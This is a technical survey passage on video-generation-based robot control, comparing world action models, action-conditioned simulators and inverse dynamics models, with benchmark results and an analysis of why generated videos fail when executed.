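DreamZero is the most thoroughly tested of these joint models. Ye, Ge and colleagues built it at NVIDIA from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). They added only small networks that convert the robot's joint positions and actions into tokens and back, then trained nearly all of the generator's weights with the combined loss.

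The model works in chunks of 1.6 seconds. For the two-armed AgiBot G1, each chunk contains two latent frames and 48 actions. During standard training, the video and the actions always have the same noise level. An action token can attend to the instruction, the joint positions, real frames from the last few seconds and the still-noisy future frames of its own chunk. After the robot moves, the software replaces the generated frames in the model's memory with what the cameras recorded, so errors in the video don't build up from chunk to chunk.

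Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of people operating the AgiBot by remote control in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices. They chose variety over repetition. An average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks. They trained a separate version on the DROID dataset for the single-armed Franka. They compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. For the AgiBot comparison, both VLAs had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same 500 hours as DreamZero.

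All the tests took place in new environments with new objects. The "new tasks" were also absent from DreamZero's robot data, and included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The scores include partial credit for progress.

| Average task progress (%) | Best VLA | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 27.4 | 62.2 |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 16.3 | 39.5 |
| Franka, new tasks | 33 | 49 |

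On the AgiBot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA in both tests, each with 80 attempts. On the Franka, it made about one and a half times as much. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts at the new Franka tasks (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 for GR00T (12.5%) and 3 of 40 for π0.5 (7.5%).

VLAs with no prior robot training scored close to zero on the AgiBot, even when scaled up to 14 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a video generator is a better starting point than a vision-language model for learning from a modest amount of varied robot data. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and loss, because DreamZero differs from the VLAs in both.

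Smaller experiments help explain the result. On easy pick-and-place tasks, task progress was 50% with varied data and 33% with the same number of hours of repetitive data. It was 21% with a 5-billion-parameter generator, which more often generated things that weren't there. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the generated video, which the robot then followed accurately. DreamZero's failure to reach the hidden button in VERA's tests fits this pattern.

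DreamZero can also learn from video without action labels. For each of nine new tasks, Ye and colleagues recorded eight demonstrations with a different robot (20 minutes of video in total) and eight with people (12 minutes). They continued training the model on an equal mix of these videos and its original data, applying only the video loss to the new recordings. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot videos and to 54.3% with the human ones.

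These gains are promising but uncertain. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so if the tests were independent, each gain would be about 1.2 to 1.4 times its standard error. The two gains also share a baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would have inflated both. In another test, the researchers adapted DreamZero to the second robot with 30 minutes of recordings, and it could follow instructions about objects that weren't in them, such as pumpkins and teddy bears.

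A straightforward version was too slow, taking 5.7 seconds on one GPU to produce 1.6 seconds of motion. Ye and colleagues split the work between two GPUs, reused earlier results when successive denoising steps barely differed, and stored the weights at lower precision. They also trained a variant to predict clean actions from noisy video so that one denoising step could be enough, though this variant made less progress on tasks. Together, these changes cut the time to 150 milliseconds on two GB200s, a 38-fold speedup.

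At that rate the model can produce about seven new action chunks a second. Execution is asynchronous, so the robot still receives individual commands at a steady 30 a second. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that VLAs can make more than 20 predictions a second on consumer GPUs.

### Video first, then actions

*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes LingBot-VA, a model that predicts a block of video before it predicts the matching actions. Video and actions form one sequence in time, with each latent frame followed by four actions. A large network initialized from the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 processes the video tokens, and a much narrower one processes the action tokens. The two networks have separate weights but share their attention layers, a design called a mixture of transformers.

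The attention mask lets each token attend only to earlier tokens. An action token can attend to the predicted frames for its block, all earlier frames and actions, and the instruction. Video tokens can also attend to earlier actions, which helps the generator keep track of the arm's position. As in DreamZero, real camera frames replace the predicted ones after each block. Training the action part on noisy frames also lets the robot stop denoising the video early.

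During training, the action part receives recorded future frames instead of generated ones, a method called teacher forcing. This makes training efficient because the software can train on every block of a recording at once, but the action part doesn't train on frames with the kinds of mistakes the generator makes.

In real-world tests, LingBot-VA's success rate was 20 points higher than π0.5's. When Li and colleagues removed the video prediction stage, the success rate fell from 92.93% to 48.31%. They argue that the current and next frames alone aren't enough to infer an action accurately, because the right action may depend on, for instance, whether the robot has already grasped an object.

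### Comparing the orders on one backbone

Published success rates don't show which coupling is best, because the systems differ in many other ways. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares four couplings built on the same generator and trained with the same data and settings, with equal weights for the two losses. Each coupling predicts 16 actions at a time. The table gives average success over three training runs.

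| Order of prediction | All four LIBERO groups (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video, then actions | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Both at once, unable to read each other | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Both at once, able to read each other | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Actions, then video | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Predicting the video first did best, but all four scores are close to the maximum and within two points of each other. In the second row, the action tokens had no access to the predicted future, yet the policy succeeded 98.0% of the time, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a policy uses its video prediction. On three real-world two-armed tasks, including toasting bread and completing the last layer of a small Rubik's cube, predicting the video first succeeded 92.1% of the time and joint denoising 91.9%.

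The generator's training mattered far more. Yu and colleagues had continued training Wan2.2 on about 14,600 hours of video without action labels, roughly half of it showing simulated robots. They also made the generator causal during this training, so that each block of video could depend on earlier blocks but not later ones. The video-first policy succeeded on LIBERO-Long 97.8% of the time when trained from this adapted version and 68.4% of the time when trained from the original Wan2.2. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the robot video from that of the causal design.

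Another project with the same name, *OpenWAM* (2026), favours denoising video and actions in step. It also recommends giving the actions their own network capacity and explicit access to the predicted future. The two projects disagree about the best denoising order, but the differences in the Stanford table are so small that the best choice may depend on the training recipe.

### In what sense the action part is an IDM

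During training, the action part of these models receives information about a future and has to produce the actions that led to it, as an IDM does. Hu and colleagues call theirs an implicit inverse dynamics model because it can infer the commands by tracking the arm's motion within the hidden features. Ye and colleagues write DreamZero as a video predictor multiplied by an IDM that doesn't receive the instruction, much like the factorisation behind systems with a separate IDM. But DreamZero's training loss conditions the whole network on the instruction, including the action tokens. LingBot-VA's paper also introduces its action part as a function of two frames, but that part is trained with the instruction and the full history.

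| System | What the action part reads about the future | How the instruction reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| VidMan | features from every layer, after one pass | through the features |
| Video Prediction Policy | features from several layers, after one pass | directly and through the features |
| Video Policy | features from five layers, at every denoising step | through the features |
| Cosmos Policy | future images while they are still noisy | directly |
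| DreamZero | future frames while they are still noisy | directly |
| LingBot-VA | the predicted frames for the block | directly |

Any IDM trained on task demonstrations can learn to predict the next action without using the predicted future. Access to the instruction makes this easier for the action part of a joint network. The action part could then output a good action alongside a bad video, or keep doing a familiar task when the video shows a new one.

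Yu and colleagues compared inverse dynamics models (IDMs) that received different amounts of context. They trained several IDMs on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, froze them and connected them to video predictors adapted to four other tasks. The full-context IDMs received the instruction, earlier frames and past actions. The local-context IDMs received only the current frame, the robot's current pose and the future frames.

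Some of the IDMs also learned from counterfactual data. To make it, the researchers reset the simulator to moments from the demonstrations and executed different actions, such as reversing movements or closing the gripper at the wrong time. They recorded 32,000 of these sequences, most of which were not expected to complete the task.

| Tasks completed (%) | Original ten tasks | Four new tasks |
|---|---|---|
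| Full context, demonstrations only | 97.8 | 44.5 |
| Full context, with counterfactual data | 92.2 | 47.0 |
| Local context, demonstrations only | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| Local context, with counterfactual data | 94.4 | 84.0 |

With demonstrations alone, removing the instruction and the history cut success on the original tasks from 97.8% to 25.8%. The frames contained the necessary information, because the local inverse dynamics model (IDM) reached 94.4% without those inputs once it had counterfactual data. So the full-context model had probably learned to rely heavily on its extra inputs. This reliance helped on familiar tasks but hurt performance on new ones, where the local IDM did almost twice as well.

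The full-context model still used the video, though. On one new task, putting a book in the left compartment of a caddy, the original model never succeeded. When the researchers replaced its video predictor with one adapted to this task and left the action part unchanged, it succeeded 90% of the time. On two tasks that involved turning on a stove and placing a frying pan, the same replacement left success at zero. The action part therefore behaves partly like an IDM and partly like an ordinary policy, in proportions that vary by task.

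The local IDM's success also qualifies LingBot-VA's argument for using the full history. Yu and colleagues' IDM receives the positions of the gripper's fingers, which can show whether the robot is already holding something. A robot that measures its own pose may not need to infer it from past actions.

### When action training damages the generator

Adding an action part to a video generator can also weaken what it learned from video. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) give this as one of two reasons why world action models often fail in unfamiliar situations. The other is that general video models are poor at following instructions about handling objects. For the first reason, they cite earlier work by Mishra and colleagues. Their main experiments don't compare the same generator before and after action training.

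The LIBERO-OOD results show how badly the policies generalise. The benchmark recombines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks, and every model in the table was trained only on standard LIBERO.

| Success (%) | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 10.5 |
| Fast-WAM, another world action model | 97.6 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, a VLA | 96.9 | 26.8 |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 98.8 | 63.9 |

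Action training may have damaged the video generators of the two other world action models, which would explain their collapse. But π0.5 also lost most of its success, even though it has no video generator, so memorising a small set of demonstrations could explain much of the drop.

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to train the video generator thoroughly before adding actions. They adapted the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 using clips that each show one complete step of a task, such as picking up a particular cup, with a detailed caption naming the hand, object and motion. The resulting generator followed 90% of robot instructions, compared with 78% for NVIDIA's 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3. When they used fixed-length clips instead, which may not match their captions, the generator followed 42%.

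The generator was then trained to predict eight seconds of robot video in a single denoising step, which takes about 0.12 seconds. After that, a 0.9-billion-parameter action network was added that reads the generator's internal features. Early in action training, the generator's original weights were frozen and only a small set of added weights was trained, a technique called LoRA. The finished system produces two seconds of actions in about 0.22 seconds.

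On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts across ten task categories without training on those tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 40.0% and Fast-WAM in 20.5%, after Guo and colleagues trained both on the same ALOHA recordings. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves objects and changes the tasks, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the best VLA. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, it reached 32.3%, ahead of the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra at 22.5%.

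These results are good evidence for better video training, but weaker evidence for preserving the generator's weights. Video Prediction Policy 2 was trained on far more video of people and robots handling objects than most of its competitors. For RoboDojo, its developers first adapted the generator to the benchmark's videos, then trained it jointly with the action network. For DreamZero, Ye and colleagues got better results by updating the generator's own weights than by using LoRA.

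## Action-conditioned simulators: predicting the video from the actions

Cosmos Policy can compare several action chunks because it also predicts where each one would lead. An action-conditioned simulator makes only that prediction. It is a forward dynamics model that outputs video, like the one in *DriftWorld* (2026), which samples future frames from

$$p\big(x_{1:k} \;\big|\; x_{-F:0},\; a_{1:k}\big)$$

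where $x_0$ is the current frame, $F$ is the number of earlier frames in the history and $a_i$ is the action that leads from frame $x_{i-1}$ to frame $x_i$. The formula contains no instruction. A video planner that receives "put the cup on the plate" generates a video of success, whereas a simulator that receives the commands for a clumsy grasp should generate a video of the cup falling over.

A simulator doesn't choose actions. To get a policy from one, developers either use it to search through possible actions or train a policy inside it.

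### Making a video generator obey actions

Several of UniPi's developers helped build UniSim, an early attempt at a general simulator. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* that no single dataset had everything they needed. Robot recordings had precise commands but were scarce, while captioned web images showed many objects but almost no movement. They therefore converted every kind of action to one format. A language model turns a description such as "open the drawer" into a list of numbers, and the software appends the robot's motor commands, rounded to discrete values, if the recording includes them. For 3D scans of buildings, the researchers derived actions such as "turn left" from the camera positions. They treated a captioned photo as a one-frame video with the caption as its action.

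UniSim's network has 5.6 billion parameters and took 20 days to train on 512 Google TPUs. It generates the next stretch of video from the latest frames and an action. UniPi used classifier-free guidance to make the video follow the instruction, and UniSim uses it to make the video follow the action. For longer simulations, UniSim feeds the generated frames back in as history. When Yang and colleagues chained eight text actions this way, objects put in drawers were still there later. But the model uses only a few recent frames, so an apple could vanish from a closed drawer. It also failed to detect impossible requests. When the action was "wash hands" and the scene was a robot at a table, the table could turn into a sink.

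UniSim is close to a video planner when its actions are text, because the generator has to determine the motion for an instruction like "open the drawer". Motor commands already specify the motion, so the generator only has to predict the consequences.

*CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) trains simulators on recordings from many different robots. Its main action format has seven numbers per frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far open it is, scaled to each robot's range. Each generated frame attends to its own action instead of a summary of the whole sequence, which makes fine control possible. Human videos don't come with these numbers, so one version of CLAP trains first on latent actions, 32-number codes that a separate network infers from pairs of frames. Liu and Shorinwa then replace the action input and continue training with recorded gripper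 poses. Another version, which used poses written as text, lost precision and drifted in longer videos.

Absolute positions worked better than displacements as numerical input. On DROID, LPIPS error, which measures how different two images look, was 0.215 with absolute positions and 0.257 with displacements, whose errors add up over time. The version that began with latent actions scored 0.204, almost the same as the 0.205 of Ctrl-World, a simulator trained only on DROID. Three quarters of CLAP's training samples also came from DROID, so this is a limited test of whether other robots' recordings help.

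Each call to CLAP processes a window of 11 frames, six past and five new in training, and takes 1.5 to 3.2 seconds depending on the GPU. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) make their model less general in order to make it faster. They train a small model for each task on about 600 recordings of a robot interacting freely with the relevant objects, which one person can collect in six hours. The model takes the robot's commands directly as input, sometimes with restrictions such as movement in a plane. It is a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that learns to get from noise to a clean result in very few steps. During training, they add slight noise to the past frames so that the model learns to predict from its own imperfect output.

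The Interactive World Simulator runs at 15 frames per second on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and stays stable for more than ten minutes. The robot recordings have ten steps per second, so the simulator is faster than real time. Its frames are only 128 by 128 pixels. DriftWorld is also designed for speed and predicts the future frames in a single pass.

### Searching for an action with V-JEPA 2-AC

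Planning requires far more simulation than generating one video to watch, because the software has to simulate every action it considers. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a simulator, V-JEPA 2-AC, that reduces the computation by never generating pixels. An encoder pretrained on about 22 million videos and images turns each frame into a grid of features. A second network, with 300 million parameters, learns to predict the next grid from the current one, the gripper's pose and the action. It trained on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings, including failed attempts, and used no task labels.

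The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired result. Let $z_k$ be the features of the current frame, $s_k$ the gripper's pose, $z_g$ the features of the goal picture and $P$ the predicted features after $T$ actions. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\|\, P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \,\big\|_1$$

It uses the cross-entropy method, a search that starts from random guesses:

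1. Draw 800 candidate actions from a bell curve centred on no movement.
2. Simulate each one and measure how far the predicted features are from the goal.
3. Keep the best candidates and fit a new bell curve to them.
4. Repeat until there have been ten rounds, then execute the centre of the final curve.

The robot then takes a new picture and the search starts again. In the reported comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper up to about 13 centimetres.

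V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to choose one action on an RTX 4090. With an action-conditioned version of the Cosmos video generator, the same search took four minutes with only 80 candidates per round. By these figures, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates about 500 candidates per second and Cosmos about three. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions therefore takes about five minutes of computing with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

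The table shows average success in two labs absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. Octo is a VLA that also accepts goal images.

| Success (%) | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
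| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

Cosmos, tested in one of the labs, reached the target position 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task.

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers supplied part of the plan. For pick-and-place, they provided three pictures showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so the search only had to find actions that led to the next picture. Planning further ahead is harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model has to infer from the picture which direction each command will move the arm.

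Longer action sequences make random guessing impractical, so other planners take their candidates from trained policies. Liu and Shorinwa drew two action chunks from each of two policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct-2, and simulated all four with CLAP. GPT-5 mini scored each simulated video from its first and last frames, and the robot executed the highest-scoring chunk. Across five tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 90%, compared with 76% for π0.5 alone and 69% for MolmoAct-2 alone.

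Much of this gain comes from using the right policy for each task. MolmoAct-2 was better at picking up a measuring tape and π0.5 at picking up a toy lobster, and the planner beat the better policy by one trial on each task. Its lead was larger on the fish task, where it succeeded 75% of the time and each policy succeeded 50%. The study compared the planner only with the two policies on their own. Letting GPT-5 mini choose without seeing simulated futures would show how much the simulator contributed.

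### A stated score instead of a likely video

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) defines planning as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. If $x$ is the current scene, $Y(a)$ the video that would result from action $a$, and $U$ a score for videos, the best action among the options $\mathcal{B}$ is

$$a^\star(x) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{B}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(Y(a)) \mid X = x\,\big]$$

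An action's regret is the expected utility the planner loses by choosing it instead of the best action. To keep regret low, a simulator needs to rank actions correctly, and realistic video isn't enough for that. A simulator may still rank actions well when its video is slightly blurred. If every grasp succeeds in the simulator, its videos could be convincing but useless for choosing a grasp.

An instruction-conditioned video planner outputs a likely course of action without comparing it to alternatives that might work better. Vidar and 1X's system do generate several videos and pick one, but each video shows what should happen, and the robot may be unable to reproduce it. A simulator starts from commands the robot can execute, so its errors are in predicting what those commands will do.

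Explicit search lets developers change the score without retraining the simulator, and it can find actions that nobody demonstrated. But developers have to provide a score and train the simulator on failures as well as successes, since it can't otherwise learn what a failed grasp looks like.

What a success demonstrates also depends on where the candidate actions come from. V-JEPA 2-AC starts from random actions, so its competence comes from the simulator, the search and the goal images, whereas CLAP's candidates come from policies that can often already do the task.

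### Training a policy inside the simulator

A policy trained in a simulator doesn't need a search before every action. Yang and colleagues first trained a vision-language model to imitate demonstrations of a robot pushing blocks, then trained it further in UniSim with reinforcement learning. A separate network estimated how close each simulated frame was to completing the task, and the training made actions that led to higher estimates more likely. Success rose from 58% to 81% across 48 tasks, and from 12% to 71% on tasks that involved pointing at a block.

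But these percentages come from people judging videos that UniSim itself generated, so the policy may partly have learned to do well in UniSim. The researchers also ran the policy on a real robot, where it moved a blue cube to a green circle. Liu and Shorinwa measured a similar method on real hardware. After practice in CLAP, a policy's success at putting a carrot in a bowl rose from 80% to 88%, or two more successes in 25 trials.

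Wang and colleagues collected human demonstrations in the Interactive World Simulator. The operator moves a control device and watches a simulated robot pick up, for example, a simulated mug. For each task, they trained policies on either 100 of these demonstrations or 100 from the real robot, then compared average scores on the real tasks.

| Average task score (%) | Simulated demonstrations | Real demonstrations |
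|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| ACT | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 88.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that simulated and real data are comparable. Their results for Diffusion Policy and ACT, two common imitation methods, support this, but π0.5 scored almost 16 points lower with simulated data. Each score for a real task comes from only ten trials. Collecting simulated data frees up the robot, but people still have to demonstrate the tasks.

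A simulator can also help train a world action model, whose predicted frames and actions may not match. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) runs the model's actions through a frozen simulator and uses any mismatch between the simulated video and the model's own predicted video as feedback.

### Doing an IDM's job by search

A simulator can recover the actions behind a video without an IDM. The software guesses some actions, simulates them, compares the result with the target video and adjusts the guess. If $\hat z_t(a)$ are the simulated features at time $t$, $z_t^{\text{vid}}$ the features of the target video and $\phi$ scales a list of features to length one, the search looks for

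$$\hat a_{0:T-1} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_t \big\|\, \phi(\hat z_t(a)) - \phi(z_t^{\text{vid}}) \,\big\|^2$$

If the generated video shows something impossible, no actions will match it. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, therefore let the search depart from the video. Their method, GVP-WM, adjusts the future states $z$ and the actions together:

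$$\min_{z,\,a}\;\; \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\| \phi(z_t) - \phi(z_t^{\text{vid}}) \big\|^2 + \beta\, \big\| z_T - z_g \big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|a_t\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_{t+1} = f(z_{t-H:t},\, a_{t-H:t})$$

The three terms, weighted by $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, keep the states close to the video, bring the final state close to a goal image and favour small actions. The constraint requires every step to agree with the simulator $f$, which uses $H$ earlier steps.

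Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM in simulation on pushing a T-shaped block and moving through a door in a wall. Wan generated videos leading from the starting image to the goal image, and GVP-WM and a UniPi-style IDM received the same videos. The table covers 25-step tasks.

| Success (%) | Block, IDM | Block, search | Wall, IDM | Wall, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from the original Wan | 0 | 56 | 30 | 86 |
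| Video from Wan fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations | 10 | 80 | 40 | 94 |
| Recorded expert video | 52 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The IDM needs one forward pass, which takes negligible time. The search took an average of 86 seconds per episode on the block task and 24 on the wall task, and 208 seconds for block tasks of 80 steps.

Much of the search's success didn't depend on the video. On the block task, GVP-WM succeeded 68% of the time without video, using the simulator and the goal picture. Videos from the original Wan lowered that rate. When Ziakas and colleagues required the states to match the video exactly and adjusted only the actions, success fell to 8% with the original Wan, 12% with the fine-tuned version and 60% with expert video. These rates are close to the IDM's, so the search helped mainly because it could ignore impossible parts of the video. Both tasks look unlike Wan's training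 footage, so its videos of a real kitchen might need less correction.

### One video model that runs in both directions

Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, trained a video generator to complete a partly hidden video. The generator receives a picture $I_0$ of the starting scene and a video in which only certain things are visible, with everything else grey. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of visible things and $e_i$ is the region of the video that thing $i$ occupies, the model estimates

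$$p\big(\{e_i\}_{i \notin \mathcal{S}} \;\big|\; \{e_j\}_{j \in \mathcal{S}},\, I_0\big)$$

Given the robot's motion, the generator predicts what happens to the objects, as a simulator does. It can also take a mug's desired path and generate video of a robot moving the mug along it.

To simulate a set of commands, the software draws a 3D model of the robot in the poses those commands would produce. Some of the training data instead uses cut-outs of the robot from real videos, but these can reveal where an object will be, because an object in front of the gripper leaves a gap in its outline. The drawn robots avoid this problem. Showing the robot as pixels also helps with unfamiliar robots. On a two-armed robot absent from training, the LPIPS error was 0.123, compared with 0.196 for Ctrl-World, which receives numerical commands.

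Alzayer and colleagues adapted a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan with only 15 hours of video. Every training example gave the model the robot's motion, but the model could also generate that motion from the desired motion of an object. In a simulated task, it received the desired motion of a mug from a coffee machine to a table and generated the robot's motion. A separate IDM then recovered the commands from the generated motion. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, more than any of the three imitation policies tested.

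The video model had never trained on this task. But the input specified the mug's path, and the IDM, which had trained on 100 demonstrations of the task, could have supplied some of the skill. The result is better evidence that the generator can predict how an arm should move an object than that it can plan where the object should go.

The same model can help choose between candidate actions. Alzayer and colleagues simulated up to ten candidates from a policy and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the best. Success rose with the number of candidates. They also found that simulated attempts succeeded more often than real ones, and Wang and colleagues found a slight bias in the same direction on most of their tasks.

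### When the search exploits the simulator's errors

An optimistic simulator is a particular problem for search. The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus an error, $\hat c(a) = c(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The search keeps plans with a low $\hat c$, which include both good plans and plans whose cost the simulator underestimates. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of four will appear, on average, about one standard deviation better than it is. With 300 candidates, the gap is about 2.9 standard deviations. Repeated rounds of search can widen this gap by drawing new candidates near the plans that benefited from errors.

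In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the current plan after every round of a cross-entropy search. They used DINO-WM, the same simulator as in GVP-WM's tests, on a similar wall task. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30-round search, but the plan at the end of it failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

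Seven of the 13 tested combinations of simulator, task and search method lost between 14% and 68% of solved problems. The other six lost at most 8%. The failures were hard to detect from the simulator's own predictions, because the search had selected predicted futures that looked successful. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped on the wall task but not on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the bad plans were combinations of ordinary actions that the simulator mispredicted.

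Tian and colleagues traced the problem on the wall task to an error in the training data. With each action, the recorded position changed only half as much as the position shown in the frames. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

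Their other remedy uses an IDM to check the simulator. If the action that the IDM, $g$, recovers from two neighbouring predicted states doesn't match the planned one, the plan's cost rises:

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda \,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\|\, g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \,\big\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of blocks of five actions in the plan. The simulator predicts one state per block, and two states can reveal only the block's total movement, so the IDM estimates the sum $s(a_t)$. With this check, success rose from 39% to 76% on the wall task and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, while planning took at most 3.1% longer. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success sometimes fell.

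Stopping the search early and replanning from new pictures also limits the damage. With ten rounds per search and a second plan if the first failed, success on the wall task was 88% without the check and 89% with it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead takes the action sequences that the search proposes, corrects the resulting trajectories and trains the simulator on them, to teach it about the unfamiliar states the search reaches.

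## Why a video of success can fail when executed

A video planner can generate a video of success that the robot fails to reproduce, even though the planner doesn't search over actions and so can't exploit a simulator's errors. The frames may contain small errors that matter during execution, such as a gripper that closes slightly beside the cup. Or the frames may be accurate but show a lucky outcome that the same actions would rarely produce.

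### Changing only the frames

When a robot fails after following a generated video, the fault may lie in the video or in the inverse dynamics model (IDM). It is hard to tell which, because an IDM trained on the same tasks can output good actions from bad frames. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues addressed this by freezing one IDM and changing only the source of its frames.

AoE, short for "Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere", is an inverse dynamics model (IDM) with about 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 9,637 hours of recordings, about two fifths of them simulated. Many IDMs output commands in one setup's coordinates, so the same movement has different numbers on different setups. AoE instead describes the movement from the camera's viewpoint. From two frames, it predicts where each gripper starts and ends in the image, how much its distance from the camera changes, how it rotates and whether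 it should be open or closed. Ordinary geometry then converts this into a robot pose, using the camera's calibration and the robot's current position. On unseen tasks, AoE succeeded 29.2% of the time, while a version that predicted 3D poses directly never succeeded, even though it fitted its training data better.

Zhao and colleagues trained the video generators, Wan2.2 and Cosmos, on the LIBERO-90 tasks after removing every task that appeared in the test. They also excluded the test tasks from AoE's training. For RoboTwin, they trained on 25 tasks and tested on the other 25, then swapped the two groups.

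| Tasks completed (%) | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded actions | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AoE with recorded video | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| AoE with Cosmos video | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| AoE with Wan2.2 video | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Cosmos, any of 50 videos succeeds | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Wan2.2, any of 50 videos succeeds | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The first row is the practical upper limit, since even the original actions fail in more than a quarter of the LIBERO trials. Recovering the actions from recorded video lowers the success rate by another 15 points on LIBERO and by less on RoboTwin. Switching to generated video eliminates nearly all of the remaining successes. The last two rows also overstate how well the generators would work in practice, because a real robot wouldn't know in advance which of the 50 videos to follow.

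When generated videos fail, the problem is very probably in the videos rather than in AoE's handling of unfamiliar images, because two different methods fail on the same videos. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 300 recordings in which the gripper was visible and replaying the actions worked. AoE succeeded on 93.7% of them with the recorded frames, and on 91.3% after the frames had gone through the generator's autoencoder, so compression does little harm. With generated frames it succeeded on 2.0%. A separate method that recovers the motion by geometry succeeded on 92.0% with recorded frames and 3.0% with generated ones.

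### A few pixels in the wrong place

According to Zhao and colleagues, the generators used their capacity on the background and got the gripper wrong. The gripper looked flat, its fingers were in impossible positions, or the video contained things that did not match the starting image.

People often miss these errors. Three raters, who didn't know where each video came from, watched 200 videos from each source. They judged that 65.0% of Wan2.2's videos showed the task completed, but only one of the 200 worked when executed.

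Zhao and colleagues then deliberately shifted the gripper by four pixels relative to the object in short recorded clips. Execution success fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters still found 86.0% of the videos plausible. An edit of the same size to the background lowered success only to 72.5%.

They also tried the reverse, pasting correct regions from real recordings into generated clips. Success was 1.5% before any repair. It rose to 3.0% with a corrected background, 18.5% with a corrected gripper, and 32.0% when they corrected the whole region where the gripper meets the object. This is good evidence that contact geometry is the largest single problem. There are other problems too, because even the last repair left success far below the level of recorded clips.

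Standard measures of image quality barely detect such errors. When one generated video succeeds at a task and another fails, SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, scores the successful one higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing the actions that AoE recovers from the generated and recorded frames identifies the successful video 79% of the time.

### Realistic videos that don't work

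*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in well-known commercial and open generators. The benchmark gives each generator a picture and an instruction, converts the resulting video into robot actions and runs them in a simulator. The robot videos averaged between 96.3 and 99.5 out of 100 on PAI-Bench, an existing test of whether videos look plausible, but most of them failed when executed.

Wan 2.6, the best general-purpose generator in the comparison, did much better when it generated videos of a human hand. Software then tracked the hand and converted its motion into gripper motion. The benchmark used ten starting layouts per task, and the objects differed somewhat between the two settings.

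| Success with Wan 2.6 (%) | Human hand | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 100 | 40 |
| Put an object on a plate | 70 | 20 |
| Put an object in a drawer and close it | 80 | 0 |

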